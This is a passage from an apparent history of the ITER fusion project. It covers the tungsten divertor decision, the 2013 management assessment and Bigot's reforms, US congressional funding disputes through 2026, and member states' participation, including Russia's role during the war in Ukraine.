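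To test the alternative, JET's operators replaced the carbon lining between 2009 and 2011 with beryllium on the main wall and tungsten in the divertor, the combination then planned for ITER. The vessel then retained at most a tenth as much fuel. In 2013 the experimenters also exposed a tungsten edge to the plasma and let bursts from the plasma's edge melt it. About 150 bursts of 0.3 megajoules moved almost a millimetre of metal, but this had little effect on the plasma and caused no disruption.

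*ITER advisory board gives green light for technical changes* (Griffith, 2013) reports that the advisers based their recommendation on this melting experiment and on successful heat tests of tungsten prototypes in St Petersburg. In November the Council decided to skip the carbon divertor and start with a tungsten one, which saved the cost of one divertor. At the same meeting, it added the coils inside the vessel to the project's baseline (ITER, 2013). The two decisions were linked because, without carbon, the operators would need to control bursts much earlier.

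The newer, less favourable forecasts of ITER's confinement are based partly on JET's metal-wall data. JET's melting test used bursts much smaller than ITER's uncontrolled ones. It showed that an experiment can continue after a little melting, but not how a damaged divertor would perform over years of use. Pitts was still reporting new simulations of melting in 2025, when the divertor's parts were already in series production.

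### Did ITER fix its hardware too early?

Hawryluk and colleagues argue that the project and the research community helped each other, because building ITER showed which problems mattered and researchers sometimes had solutions to problems that nobody had yet stated. Edge bursts are a good example. DIII-D had suppressed them before the treaty, but having to specify ITER's coils led physicists to ask how strong the field had to be, where the coils should go and why other machines had failed to suppress them. Pellet tests on eight tokamaks and experiments with JET's new wall also answered questions that the project had raised. ITER's engineering handbook adds that solutions developed separately may not fit together if designers put off combining them in one machine.

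There is also good evidence that the project settled parts of the design too soon. The clearest case is the coils inside the vessel. Engineers had discussed them for a decade, then had to fit 29 of them, with their cables and cooling, into a vessel designed without them. The magnets had a similar problem. Mitchell thinks that thicker or better-shaped coil cases might have made one set of reinforcing rings unnecessary, but there was little time or money to improve the structure between 2001 and 2007.

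The limits on cost and schedule also led to decisions that the project later reversed. In 2007 the magnet experts wanted to test the finished toroidal coils at low temperature, which would have cost €30 million to €50 million and caused a delay of about three months. Spears and colleagues record that the project rejected on-site tests. In June 2023 it approved a test facility at Cadarache for about five of those coils and one poloidal field coil.

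Which reading is right depends on the problem. Experiments on existing tokamaks could show that ITER needed burst control, faster vertical control and less ripple, and much of that evidence was available by 2007. A design team with the authority to make changes during the negotiations could probably have dealt with these problems earlier and more cheaply. Experiments on smaller machines cannot settle the questions of runaway electrons at 15 million amperes and the width of the heat channel, so waiting longer would mainly have postponed the answers. For those, the better course was to build with room for change, and ITER's replaceable divertor and ports allowed more change than its vessel and magnets.

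## 2010 to 2016: the management assessment and the reforms

The ITER Council approved a schedule in July 2010. By 2013 the official dates were November 2020 for first plasma and 2027 for deuterium-tritium operation, and hardly anyone involved believed them. The US Energy Department was planning for first plasma in 2023 and allowing for another year's delay, according to GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014), an audit for Congress. Osamu Motojima, who had replaced Kaname Ikeda as director-general in 2010, told an American audience in *Status Report of the ITER Project* (2013) that the schedule was inconsistent with a 23-month delay to the tokamak building.

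In the year to August 2013, the project met about 52% of the milestones in the official schedule. Motojima also gave a figure of 92% for the most critical components, but that seems to compare results with the project's latest forecasts, which are easier to meet because they are revised as the work proceeds. Robert Iotti, an American nuclear engineer who became chair of the Council in January 2014, told Congress that when a team missed a milestone, the project would simply reschedule it (Iotti, 2014, *Testimony (Written Statement) of Robert C. Iotti*).

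The tokamak building shows how the delays arose. Europe had to build it, but the ITER Organization had to specify what would go inside, and the design was far from ready. American officials had believed the design was 80 to 90% complete when they signed the treaty, but later learned it was about 40% complete. According to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*, the European agency agreed to start building with data for the first floor only and to receive the rest in stages, but the data came late and the ITER Organization kept changing the design. *Science* (2014) reported that design disputes stopped work on the foundations for eight months from June 2013. Some European work fell up to 45 months behind.

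The ITER Organization had 565 employees and controlled the design, but the Domestic Agencies held the money for components. This arrangement led to opposite complaints. Iotti told Congress that the central staff often considered a design change essential when the agency concerned could not afford it, and the decision then stalled. Fusion for Energy complained that the ITER Organization could change a specification without paying for the consequences.

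The treaty requires a management assessment every two years, so the Council had already heard much of this. It had not acted on many of the 2009 recommendations, and an Indian team raised many of the same problems in 2011. American officials wrote papers on the unreliable schedule and circulated them among the other members. They never submitted a formal proposal, and they told GAO this was because earlier Council chairs put off difficult discussions and ran meetings mainly to reach consensus.

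### The Madia assessment

William Madia, a former director of the Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest national laboratories in the United States, led the third assessment. He worked with Charles Shank, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, and T. J. Glauthier, a former deputy energy secretary. They reported in October 2013, warning in their summary that "the project is in a malaise and could drift out of control" (quoted in Physics Today, *Turmoil at ITER continues*, 2014).

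The Council let only its own members and a few senior managers read the report. Iotti told *Science* that outsiders who did not know the ITER agreement might have taken it for the record of a major failure. Raffi Katchadourian, a journalist at the *New Yorker*, obtained the summary and put it online. According to Claessens's *How to Manage Such a Complex Program* (2020), the ITER Organization has never officially published the full report, though Fusion Power Associates offered readers a copy on request in *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014).

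Madia's team made eleven recommendations and wanted the Council to adopt them all, because it had previously adopted a few recommendations and ignored the rest. The table compares the team's main advice with the first steps that Motojima and Iotti described.

| Advice | First steps, 2013–14 |
|---|---|
| Create a "project culture" and measure progress towards it | Motojima promised to hold managers accountable for measured results |
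| Instil a nuclear safety culture | Part of the same programme |
| Bring in a new director-general sooner | Search committee due to meet in July 2014 |
| Reduce the number of senior managers | About 25% fewer, with the Council considering 50% |
| Strengthen systems engineering (making the parts work together) | Two chief engineers and more systems engineers |
| Develop a realistic schedule | A plan for 2014 alone, then a full schedule by mid-2015 |
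| Align the interests of the ITER Organization and the agencies | A working group with senior staff from both sides |
| Simplify the bureaucracy | Fewer directorates, and in-house design drawing instead of contractors |
| Make difficult decisions in the Council even without consensus | Routine items approved in one package, leaving time for disputes |

The ITER Organization also appointed an outside board under Jean Jacquinot, a French fusion scientist, to advise on culture and check whether managers were carrying out the reforms.

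### People or structure?

Madia's team blamed some of the trouble on ITER's leadership, which it called "weak" and lacking a sense of urgency. Senior managers had insisted on keeping the official schedule even after staff had drawn up schedules they considered more realistic, and staff could not challenge it openly. The organization's culture was "more academic and research oriented", with long debates and key decisions that nobody took responsibility for. The project had so many managers that it could remove one whole level of them and work better. People who had worked closely with ITER officials told *Science* that Motojima also relied on a circle of Japanese staff who met with him daily outside the normal management structure. He declined to comment.

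Other faults would have hampered any director. The Council acted only on unanimous decisions, and political considerations often swayed its members. It had approved schedules to meet the completion dates governments wanted, without a realistic estimate of what the ITER Organization and the agencies could deliver. Agencies that disagreed with the central managers sometimes appealed secretly to the Council, where their own governments' delegates could put pressure on the managers. The project also had too many managers, partly because staff nationalities had to reflect the members' financial shares.

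It is not always clear which kind of fault was to blame. Motojima said he had sometimes been prevented from appointing the best person to a key post regardless of nationality. Iotti replied that Motojima had always had that power but had not always been willing to resist political pressure. The Council also had power it did not always use. The treaty allows a vote on most questions, so waiting for all seven members to agree was partly a habit. Madia's team could therefore tell the Council to "start acting like the board of directors that you are" without asking for a new treaty. But long delays usually raise the total budget, which requires unanimous approval, so any member could still veto the most important decisions.

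### From Motojima to Bigot

In an extraordinary session on 13 February 2014, the Council unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation, according to the ITER Organization's *ITER Council approves actions to improve project management* (2014). Iotti thought the Council's attitude had changed since 2011. The United States had threatened more than once to stop paying, which probably helped.

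Motojima accepted all the recommendations, including the one to replace him, and asked the Council for more authority in the meantime. The Council endorsed his reorganization only temporarily. In July 2014 Iotti reported that the project had met virtually all its milestones in the first five months of the year. This was encouraging, but the ITER Organization and the agencies had written that year's plan themselves only a few months earlier. Fusion for Energy's index, which compares completed milestones with planned ones, averaged 63% for 2014.

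Iotti considered a change to the treaty "virtually impossible", so the working group proposed a way to settle disputed decisions without changing it. An executive group from the ITER Organization and all seven agencies would study the options and agree on one with the director-general, who would then announce it. The best-known reform of the next director-general, Bernard Bigot, therefore began with this proposal, before he arrived.

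Bigot had run France's atomic energy commission for 12 years. He told American legislators in 2016 that he was first approached in August 2014 and would take the job only if all the members first agreed on an action plan (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2017). He submitted the plan in January 2015, and the Council endorsed it and appointed him in March. That month Pietro Barabaschi, who later succeeded Bigot at ITER, became acting director of Fusion for Energy and began reforms there.

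Bigot's executive project board brought together the agency heads and central managers at least once a month to settle disputes. Joint project teams of 20 to 50 people, chosen for their skills, took over work that the agencies and the central organization had previously divided. The US government's fusion advisory committee heard that a Korean who had worked on the KSTAR tokamak led the vessel team and a European from Fusion for Energy led the buildings team (FESAC, 2016). The buildings team put 64 people from Fusion for Energy and the central organization in one building. The agencies had so little contact with one another that staff at the four Asian agencies first saw each other's faces when Bigot addressed them by video.

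The new reserve fund compensated agencies for extra costs when the ITER Organization changed a design. This addressed the worst conflict between the agencies and the ITER Organization, because the agencies had less reason to resist a necessary change and the ITER Organization had to consider what each change would cost. Bigot had asked for a fund that he would control, but in practice the executive project board decided how to spend it, so he still needed the agencies' cooperation.

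In June 2015 he also blocked further changes that would affect the buildings. Within six months Fusion for Energy had finished designing three levels of the tokamak complex and approved the design of a fourth.

### The 2016 baseline

The full schedule was ready in November 2015, five months late. The Council approved only the milestones for 2016 and 2017 and asked for an independent review of the rest. A 14-member panel chaired by Albrecht Wagner, a former head of the German physics laboratory DESY, reported in April 2016. The panel called 2025 the "earliest possible technically achievable date" for first plasma, as Fusion Power Associates' *2025 Earliest Date for ITER Operation, Panel Says* (2016) reported. That was five years later than the old date. The panel did not accept the extra €4.6 billion that managers had requested, according to Physics Today's *Report supports ITER’s delayed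 schedule but not its ballooning budget* (2016), and the Council told the managers to continue within the members' financial limits.

In June 2016 the Council confirmed December 2025 as the date for first plasma. Operation with tritium was to follow in 2035, because much of the machine would still have to be built after first plasma.

The new schedule had a much better basis than the old one because the agencies had helped to prepare it and outsiders had checked it. But the Council had made the earliest possible date the official one. The ITER Organization later acknowledged to Congress that the schedule had "no 'float' or contingency". ITER could therefore meet the date only if nothing important went wrong for nine years, which was unlikely for the first machine of its kind. Madia's team had criticized schedules that reflected what governments wanted to hear, and the 2016 baseline only partly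 corrected that fault. Project leaders first warned in 2020 that they could not meet the 2025 date, according to Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks*.

### What the reforms changed

There is good evidence that the project worked better after 2015. Fusion for Energy's milestone index rose from 63% to 78% in a year, with clear gains in calls for tender and in carrying out contracts, though not in signing them. By June 2016 the project had met, on time or early, every milestone due since the previous November, according to FuseNet's *ITER council confirms new first plasma date*. Wagner's panel found a "substantial improvement in project performance", and the US Energy Department praised the new management and recommended that the US stay in the project. By 2020 enough large components had arrived for assembly of the tokamak to begin.

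Bigot's reforms explain only part of the improvement. The project was also moving from design to manufacturing, and Iotti had predicted in 2014 that attitudes would change once components began to arrive. The new schedule also gave everyone later deadlines. The strongest evidence that the reforms helped is the tokamak building, where designs that had been changing for years settled within months of Bigot's freeze.

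The treaty stayed the same. The agencies remained legally independent and kept their own budgets, so the executive project board could act quickly only when its members agreed. Disputes they could not settle still went to the Council, where any member could block a decision, as Iotti had warned. Wagner's panel wrote that trust between the ITER Organization and the agencies "is still not deep", according to Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats*. Bigot thought it was too late and too expensive to undo the split production of the vessel, so the joint team could only prepare for the assembly problems.

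The reforms also relied heavily on Bigot's authority. That made decisions faster, but it is less clear whether it eased one of the most serious problems of 2013, that staff found it hard to bring bad news to their managers. Michel Claessens, ITER's former head of communications, wrote in 2020 that Bigot liked "to fire people with immediate effect" and that the International Labour Organization's tribunal had ruled against the ITER Organization in several cases. Claessens (2022) also alleged "serious mismanagement problems". He had become a critic of the project by then, but Wagner's panel, which admired Bigot, had also recommended changes to the human resources department and its policies. Bigot died in office in May 2022, and Barabaschi reorganized the project again.

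## 2003 to 2026: the American fights over paying for ITER

Bigot's reforms could do little about the risk that a member might not pay. The United States owes one eleventh of ITER's construction cost, and Congress decides every year how much of that to pay. The president requests a sum, committees in the House and the Senate each write their own version, and the two chambers have to agree on a final law. The fiscal year runs from October to September and is named for the year in which it ends.

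President George W. Bush announced on 30 January 2003 that the United States would rejoin the ITER talks. The new machine was to cost about half as much as the one the country had abandoned in 1998, and the American share would be a tenth instead of a quarter. A month earlier, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, had recommended joining, provided the country also kept up a strong fusion programme at home. The Energy Department first estimated the American contribution at about $1.1 billion.

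The Energy Policy Act of 2005 allowed the government to negotiate, on conditions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025). American companies had to get at least a proportionate share of the high-technology manufacturing, and the United States was not to pay for cost overruns on components from other countries. Payment in kind met the second condition, but the United States still had to pay for its own overruns, which were expensive.

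The other six members joined ITER by treaty. According to the Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the United States joined through a congressional-executive agreement, which rests on ordinary legislation and needs no two-thirds vote in the Senate. Its obligations to its partners are the same as they would be under a treaty. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code now authorises American participation in building and operating ITER, but Congress must still appropriate the money.

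### The first missed payment

For fiscal 2008, the Energy Department requested $160 million for ITER, $100 million more than the year before. The first House and Senate bills matched its full request for fusion, although the House committee complained that ITER would take almost all the growth. In December 2007, two months after the ITER agreement came into force, the final law provided $10.7 million for related research and nothing for construction. It also barred the department from using other fusion money to make up the shortfall. AIP's *ITER* (2008) called the decision "completely unexpected".

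At a hearing in April 2008, Lamar Alexander, a Republican senator from Tennessee, called the withholding of ITER's funding an "embarrassing mistake." His state is home to Oak Ridge, the laboratory that manages the American work. AIP's *Senator Alexander Warns of $750 Million ITER Default* (2008) records his exchange with the secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice. He told her that American factories would make 80% of the hardware, and warned that withholding $160 million might expose the country to a charge of $750 million. Rice replied that she hoped Congress would fund ITER in full. The larger figure was probably an estimate of what the United States would still owe for construction if it left, and the other ITER members never tried to collect it.

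Congress seems to have restored a little of the money later that year. The Congressional Research Service puts the total for fiscal 2008 at $37 million in 2023 dollars, or roughly $26 million at the time. The next year's appropriation was almost five times larger. The default ended without a penalty, but it had deprived ITER of most of a year's American funding at the start of construction and made clear that the agreement could not force Congress to pay.

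### From $1.1 billion to $6.5 billion

| Date | Estimated cost of the American contribution |
|---|---|
| 2005 | $1.1 billion |
| January 2008 | $1.45–2.2 billion |
| 2013–14 | $4.0–6.5 billion |
| January 2017 | $4.7–6.5 billion |
| December 2023 | $6.5 billion |

Inflation up to 2023 explains less than a quarter of the increase since 2008. GAO found in a 2014 audit that the estimate had grown by almost $3 billion since the signing and the completion date had slipped by 20 years, to 2034. Much of the growth came from hardware that turned out to cost more once engineers had designed it in detail.

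GAO thought the Department of Energy had estimated its own work fairly well. But the department could not commit to a final cost or date, because American deliveries depended on an international schedule that GAO considered unreliable. GAO recommended that the department make formal proposals to the ITER Council for improving that schedule.

The Department of Energy gives a longer list of causes: delays, changes in design and scope, funding constraints, regulation, and poor management at the ITER Organization before 2015. It does not say how much each added. Some of these causes made others worse. Congress was reluctant to pay for a project without a credible schedule, and irregular payments made the American part of the schedule harder to keep.

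In January 2017 the US Department of Energy set a firm budget of $2.5 billion for the hardware needed for first plasma, because only that part of the work was mature enough to price. The full $6.5 billion budget followed almost seven years later. It includes $1.3 billion in cash for the ITER Organization and $1.36 billion for contingencies.

### The Senate tries to leave

Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, chaired the Senate subcommittee on energy spending in 2014. She had come to doubt that the United States would get what it hoped for from ITER and thought the money would do more good elsewhere. The Madia assessment had just exposed the project's poor management, and the American cost estimate had roughly tripled, both of which helped her case. In June her subcommittee proposed $75 million for fiscal 2015, half the request, and directed the Energy Department to work with the State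 Department on withdrawing. The House committee proposed $225 million. The final law provided $150 million and contained no order to withdraw.

Alexander took over the subcommittee in 2015. By then he too wanted to stop paying for ITER, and he argued that the money should go to higher priorities in American science, such as supercomputers. He proposed to pay nothing, seven years after he had called a missed payment an embarrassing mistake. The table gives the outcome of each round in millions of dollars.

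| Fiscal year | Request | Senate committee | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 150 | 75, with an order to withdraw | 150 |
| 2016 | 150 | 0 | 115 |
| 2017 | 125 | 0 | 50 |
| 2018 | 63 | 0 | 122 |

The full Senate passed its 2017 bill by 90 votes to 8, but the bill covered the entire energy and water budget, so the vote is weak evidence of how many senators wanted to leave ITER. The House kept the American contribution going through these years, and Ambrose (2017), in *FY18 Appropriations Bills*, wrote of a "longstanding rift" between the chambers.

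As part of the 2016 compromise, Congress asked the Energy Department whether the United States should stay in ITER. The department said in May 2016 that ITER was still the best candidate for producing a sustained burning plasma. It recommended staying through fiscal 2018, provided the management kept improving, and then deciding again. Congress then provided $50 million for 2017, the smallest sum since the default of 2008.

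The National Academies' committee on burning plasma research was more definite. In an interim report in December 2017 and a final one a year later, it argued that leaving ITER would isolate American scientists from the main international effort, and that the country would have to find another way to study a burning plasma and pay for it alone. The committee also wanted a national programme, costing about $200 million a year on top of existing spending, that would lead to a compact pilot plant. The Academies had given similar advice in 2002, but Congress had mostly funded ITER without the larger programme at home.

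In March 2018 Congress more than doubled ITER's appropriation, to $122 million. The management reforms probably helped. At a House hearing that month Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, said that Bigot's progress had removed the justification for withholding money, and AIP reported that only one committee member questioned whether ITER would fulfil its promise. A budget deal in February had also raised the limit on domestic spending, so appropriators had less need to choose between ITER and other programs. Congress provided $242 million a year from fiscal 2020 to 2023, and the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 added $256 million.

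### Did ITER take money from American laboratories?

Many American fusion researchers feared that ITER would consume the budget for their own experiments. The budget request for fiscal 2013 was a good example, as it proposed spending more on ITER and closing MIT's Alcator C-Mod. C-Mod last ran in 2016.

Budget figures from the Congressional Research Service only partly support the complaint. The table shows the total fusion budget minus ITER funding, in millions of 2023 dollars.

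| Fiscal year | ITER | All other fusion work |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 90 | 378 |
| 2008 | 37 | 387 |
| 2012 | 140 | 386 |
| 2013 | 162 | 331 |
| 2014 | 255 | 390 |
| 2016 | 147 | 412 |
| 2017 | 62 | 412 |
| 2018 | 146 | 493 |
| 2020 | 280 | 495 |
| 2024 | 240 | 550 |

In 2013 ITER gained $22 million and the rest of the programme lost $55 million, which is the pattern the researchers feared. In the other years from 2007 to 2017, the rest of the programme received between $378 million and $412 million, whatever happened to ITER's funding. Cuts to ITER didn't help the rest much. ITER lost more than half its money in both 2008 and 2017, and other fusion work gained $9 million in 2008 and nothing in 2017. After 2017 both budgets grew.

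American research might still have grown sooner without ITER, since research budgets stayed flat for a decade while the programme's total was rising for much of that time. Feinstein's and Alexander's argument was about science spending in general, so these figures can't settle it. But judging by the figures, researchers who hoped ITER's money would go to their own work would probably have been disappointed.

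Official advice from the field has stayed favourable. In 2024 a panel of the government's fusion advisory committee rated ITER "absolutely central" and put it in the top group of ten facilities, partly for its lessons in engineering and quality control on an industrial scale. Carter (2025) also included ITER among the priority facilities in testimony to a House subcommittee.

### What the money bought

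The largest American delivery is the central solenoid. General Atomics built its seven modules, including the spare, in California, and the first reached Cadarache in 2021. The fifth arrived in fiscal 2025, when the United States also finished delivering the structure that supports and clamps the stack of modules. The Department of Energy scheduled the last two modules for fiscal 2026, though a year earlier the American project office had expected them in 2025.

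By May 2024 the United States had delivered 60% of the hardware it owed, according to the advisory panel. Congress had by then appropriated about $2.3 billion to design and build it, or 61% of the estimated cost excluding contingencies. Deliveries seem to have kept pace with the money, although the comparison is rough because there are several ways to count a percentage of hardware. The remaining items include the cooling-water system, vacuum pumps, the plant that processes the tokamak's exhaust gas, and many of the measuring instruments. In early 2025 the Congressional Research Service gave delivery dates between 2029 and 2033 for most of these.

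It is harder to say how much the shortfalls delayed ITER as a whole. Bigot warned in late 2017 that American cuts could hold up the entire project, and the other members have no substitute if the American cooling system is late. But the sequence of events suggests that Congress did not cause the main delays. The five-year delay that the Council accepted in 2016 came before the year of lowest American funding, and its main causes were the unfinished design and late buildings. The department attributes the later slip to the pandemic and to problems making and delivering components that nobody had built before. Underfunding more likely delayed the American parts, which the machine was not yet ready for, and raised their cost by keeping the project team at work for longer.

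### The 2027 request

American funding has since fallen. Congress provided $240 million in fiscal 2024 and $200 million in 2025. The Trump administration requested only $77.5 million for 2026 (Department of Energy, *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2026 Congressional Justification*), and Congress provided $170.7 million. The administration requested $77.5 million again for 2027 (Department of Energy, *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*).

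Both requests refer to a reassessment of how ITER fits into American fusion strategy. For this, the department is using a 2024 review of ITER's new schedule by an American-led team that included experts from several other members. In the meantime, it wants to pay only for the most urgent hardware. The 2027 request contains no cash for the ITER Organization, which needs it to pay staff and assemble the machine, and the department's accounts show no new cash for 2026 either. The department would take $93 million from ITER and put $43 million of it into other fusion work. The largest increases are for partnerships with private companies and for research on breeding and processing tritium.

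The House Appropriations Committee rejected the cut. Its bill of 22 May, *Making appropriations for energy and water development and related agencies* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would raise ITER's funding slightly above its 2026 level of $171 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). *Energy, enviro spending work teeters in the Senate* (Picon, 2026) reported that work on full-year spending had stalled by late July. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own energy bill on 12 November.

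In early December 2026 Congress had still not passed a full-year budget, and a stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) identifies that law as Public Law 119-103. Stopgap laws normally continue spending at the previous year's rate, which for ITER would be $170.7 million a year.

Under the department's plan, Congress would still have to provide $3.1 billion of the $6.5 billion after 2027. Finishing by the end of 2039, as planned, would take about $260 million a year, more than any regular appropriation so far. If the project spent none of its contingency fund, $150 million a year would be enough. At $77.5 million a year, even the smaller total would take 23 years to pay, until about 2050, six years after ITER is due to reach its main goal.

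## 2003 to 2026: membership from Canada's exit to Russia's war

The United States rejoined ITER in 2003 and has stayed since, though it has withheld money and threatened to leave. Canada left that same year, before the project had a treaty. Britain left two decades later because it had taken part only through a European body that it no longer belonged to. Russia has remained a full member throughout its war in Ukraine.

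### Canada's site beside a tritium plant

In June 2001 Canada became the first country to offer ITER a site. A consortium called Iter Canada proposed Clarington, on the shore of Lake Ontario, next to the Darlington nuclear power station. Canadian reactors use heavy water, in which neutrons slowly turn deuterium into tritium, and a plant at Darlington already extracted the tritium, which is ITER's scarcest fuel.

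The consortium behind Canada's bid needed federal money, which the government would not commit. Canada left the negotiations in December 2003, the same month that ministers failed to choose between Cadarache and Rokkasho. Banks puts the stalemate that followed at 18 months. A Canadian site might have ended it without Europe or Japan losing to the other, but a government that would not finance a bid was unlikely to pay the host's large share of construction costs. Canada had not yet taken on any components, so the project did not have to find another supplier.

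Canadian fusion research had less to lose from the exit because Ottawa had ended its national fusion programme in 1997 and closed the country's main tokamak, at Varennes near Montreal. Leaving ITER removed the best reason to rebuild that programme, and Canadian companies lost the orders that membership would have brought. In 2020 Canada signed a cooperation agreement with the ITER Organization that covers tritium and the equipment for handling it. The agreement restored ITER's access to what Canada was best placed to supply, but Canada has no vote and owes no share of the construction cost.

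### Britain and Switzerland: members of a member

The European member of ITER is Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which is legally separate from the European Union but has the same member states. Euratom delivers its contribution through its agency, Fusion for Energy. A country outside the EU can take part by associating with Euratom's research programme and joining the agency. It then pays into the European share and its companies can bid for European contracts, but it has no seat of its own on the ITER Council.

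Britain left both the EU and Euratom on 31 January 2020. The trade agreement it signed that December allowed it to return as an associate, but a dispute over Northern Ireland delayed this for more than two years. In September 2023 the British government agreed to rejoin Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, but decided to stay out of Euratom's programme. Instead, it promised up to £650 million by 2027 for a national fusion programme.

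Science|Business reported that Britain stayed out because its companies had missed too many of the big construction contracts. This reason is sensible, because a country that rejoins after the main orders have been placed pays for a machine built by other countries' factories.

After the decision, British staff at Cadarache kept their existing contracts, and British suppliers could finish the work they had won. But new posts go to nationals of the members, and British companies lost their normal route to new European orders. ITER lost no components, because Euratom's obligations did not change. Britain could look for another way to stay partly involved, but Science|Business pointed out that the founding members, including Russia, would have to agree.

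Switzerland had belonged to Fusion for Energy from the start. It lost its place when the EU stopped treating it as an associate, after Switzerland broke off talks on a general treaty with the EU in 2021. Some technical work continued. In 2022, according to Fusion for Energy, engineers at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne tested an improved European gyrotron, the tube that makes microwaves for heating the plasma. In November 2025 Switzerland and the EU signed an agreement that restored Switzerland's association with Euratom's research and provided for its return to ITER from 2026.

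The European Commission's *Ex-ante Evaluation* (2025) accompanies a proposal for a single regulation to cover both Euratom's research and its payments to ITER from 2028 to 2032. Switzerland will probably have to negotiate new terms for that period, so its place in ITER still depends on its wider relations with the EU.

### What Russia supplies

Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, reports that Russia must supply ITER with 25 systems and that more than 50 Russian institutes and companies are working on them. The systems include superconductor, a poloidal field coil, ports for the top of the vacuum vessel, parts of the first wall, measuring instruments and gyrotrons. According to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*, Russia also makes the switches, heavy conductors and resistors that power and protect the magnets.

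The divertor shows how closely these parts fit with other members' parts. It consists of 54 cassettes, each with an outer target from Japan, an inner target and a body from Europe, and a central dome from Russia. A consortium in China assembles the cassettes and ships them to France. Barabaschi expected the first Russian dome in 2026. No cassette can be completed without its dome, and ITER needs all 54 cassettes before its first research campaign.

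Gyrotrons are a different case because four members make them. The 2024 plan calls for much more microwave heating than the original design, which requires three times as many gyrotrons. Nuclear Engineering International's *ITER gyrotron installation advances* dates the additional orders to 2025.

| Supplier | Original plan | Additional order | Further option | Possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
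| Japan | 8 | 20 | 4 | 32 |
| Russia | 8 | 20 | 4 | 32 |
| Europe | 6 | – | – | 6 |
| India | 2 | – | – | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 40 | 8 | 72 |

Russia's share of the gyrotrons has therefore grown from a third to 44% since the invasion. Its first eight were part of a division of work agreed long before the war, but the decision that it would supply the next 20 came in the war's fourth year. Japan and Russia were the obvious choices on technical grounds. Their first 16 tubes had passed factory tests and reached the site, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *ITER’s first gyrotron set for commissioning*, while Europe and India were still completing their designs.

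### Sanctions and shipping

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Within three weeks, the particle physics laboratory CERN had suspended Russia's observer status, and the European X-ray laser in Hamburg had frozen its agreements with Russian institutes. Ukraine's Council of Young Scientists wanted ITER to expel Russia. Jan Panek, the European Commission official responsible for ITER, told the European Parliament that the ITER treaty had no clause for excluding a signatory and that no EU sanctions then applied to fusion technology (Science|Business, *Russian participation in ITER nuclear fusion project ‘not an easy subject’*, 2022). Panek thought some lesser penalty was technically possible, but it would have needed a compromise with China and India, which had not condemned the invasion. Europe could act alone only by no longer using Russian companies for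 its own share of the work.

General treaty law offers little more. The other parties to a treaty can act together against one that seriously breaches that treaty, but the treaty Russia breached was the UN Charter, and Russia kept delivering what it owed to ITER.

In April 2022 the EU closed its ports to Russian-flagged ships and its roads to Russian lorries, but deliveries to ITER continued. The poloidal field coil, a ring nine metres wide, left Russia by sea on 1 November 2022, according to Euronews' *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France* (2022), and reached Cadarache the following February. Russian specialists also travel to France. ITER describes one team installing gyrotrons and another due from Russia to complete the connections and begin commissioning.

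It is unclear how much the war has delayed ITER. The EU's auditors suggested that Russia's involvement would bring delays and higher costs, but the project disputed this, according to Research Professional News' *Moscow “assures us of their full support”, says nuclear fusion project*. The delays that led to the 2024 plan had other main causes, including the pandemic and defective parts. Russia's largest single component arrived more than a decade before the machine is due to run.

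### The argument in Europe

In May 2025 three members of the European Parliament from the centre-right European People's Party asked the Commission how it planned to end Russia's participation in ITER. The EU had just published a plan to stop buying Russian gas, oil and nuclear fuel, which they said "is silent on fusion energy" (KSE Institute, *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor*). One of the three, Teodorescu Måwe, conceded in *Russia's involvement in ITER* (2025) that excluding one ITER member would in practice endanger the whole project. The energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, replied in July that only Russia could decide to leave, but that its influence was "minimised" (Ground News, *EU says it can't kick Russia out of flagship nuclear fusion project*).

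Contacts with Russia grew closer the following year. In June 2026, Barabaschi spoke at the St Petersburg economic forum, accepted an honorary doctorate from the Kurchatov Institute, and signed an agreement with the institute on joint research and training for young scientists, according to ITER (2026). Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, brought a large delegation to Cadarache in July.

The subject returned to the European press in September. On the 7th Jørgensen visited the site and called fusion "a key strategic technology for Europe". Two days later Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026) described a dilemma over Europe's reliance on Russian expertise and technology. According to *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare* (Andersen, 2026), critics did not want Europe to depend on Russia for a technology that might matter a great deal later, but they did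 not want to shut Russian scientists out of research in general. Neither article mentions a concrete proposal for removing Russia, and the parliamentary question they discuss was more than a year old. But the Commission was now writing a fusion strategy, which made the dependence harder to ignore.

*The unpeaceful atom* (2026), by Olena Lapenko of the Ukrainian energy think tank DiXi Group, makes the fullest case against Russia's role in ITER. It calls the project a sanctions exception that gives Russia access to technology with military uses. It also argues that ITER's legal immunities weaken oversight and that some of the Russian institutes involved also work for the defence sector. RUSI's *Rosatom is a Military Supplier* strongly supports the last point, reporting that Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation that handles the deliveries, has become an important supplier of conventional military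 technology for the war.

The claim about technology is harder to assess, because Lapenko names fields such as superconductors and cryogenics but no particular transfer. ITER helped Russia build a superconductor industry, including a plant at Glazov that can make 30 tonnes a year. But that happened mostly before 2022, and it came more from making parts in Russia than from anything Russia received in France. Lapenko also writes that Russia has strengthened its role in supplying magnet components, but the magnets are finished, and gyrotrons would have been a better example.

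Lapenko also argues that because CERN cut its ties with Russian state institutions, the real obstacle to ITER doing the same is a lack of political will. CERN shows that such a decision is possible in big science, though Lapenko acknowledges that the two organisations differ legally. A break would also do more harm to ITER, which cannot run without Russian parts it is still waiting for, whereas CERN already had a working accelerator and Russia was only an observer there.

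### Why no treaty member has left

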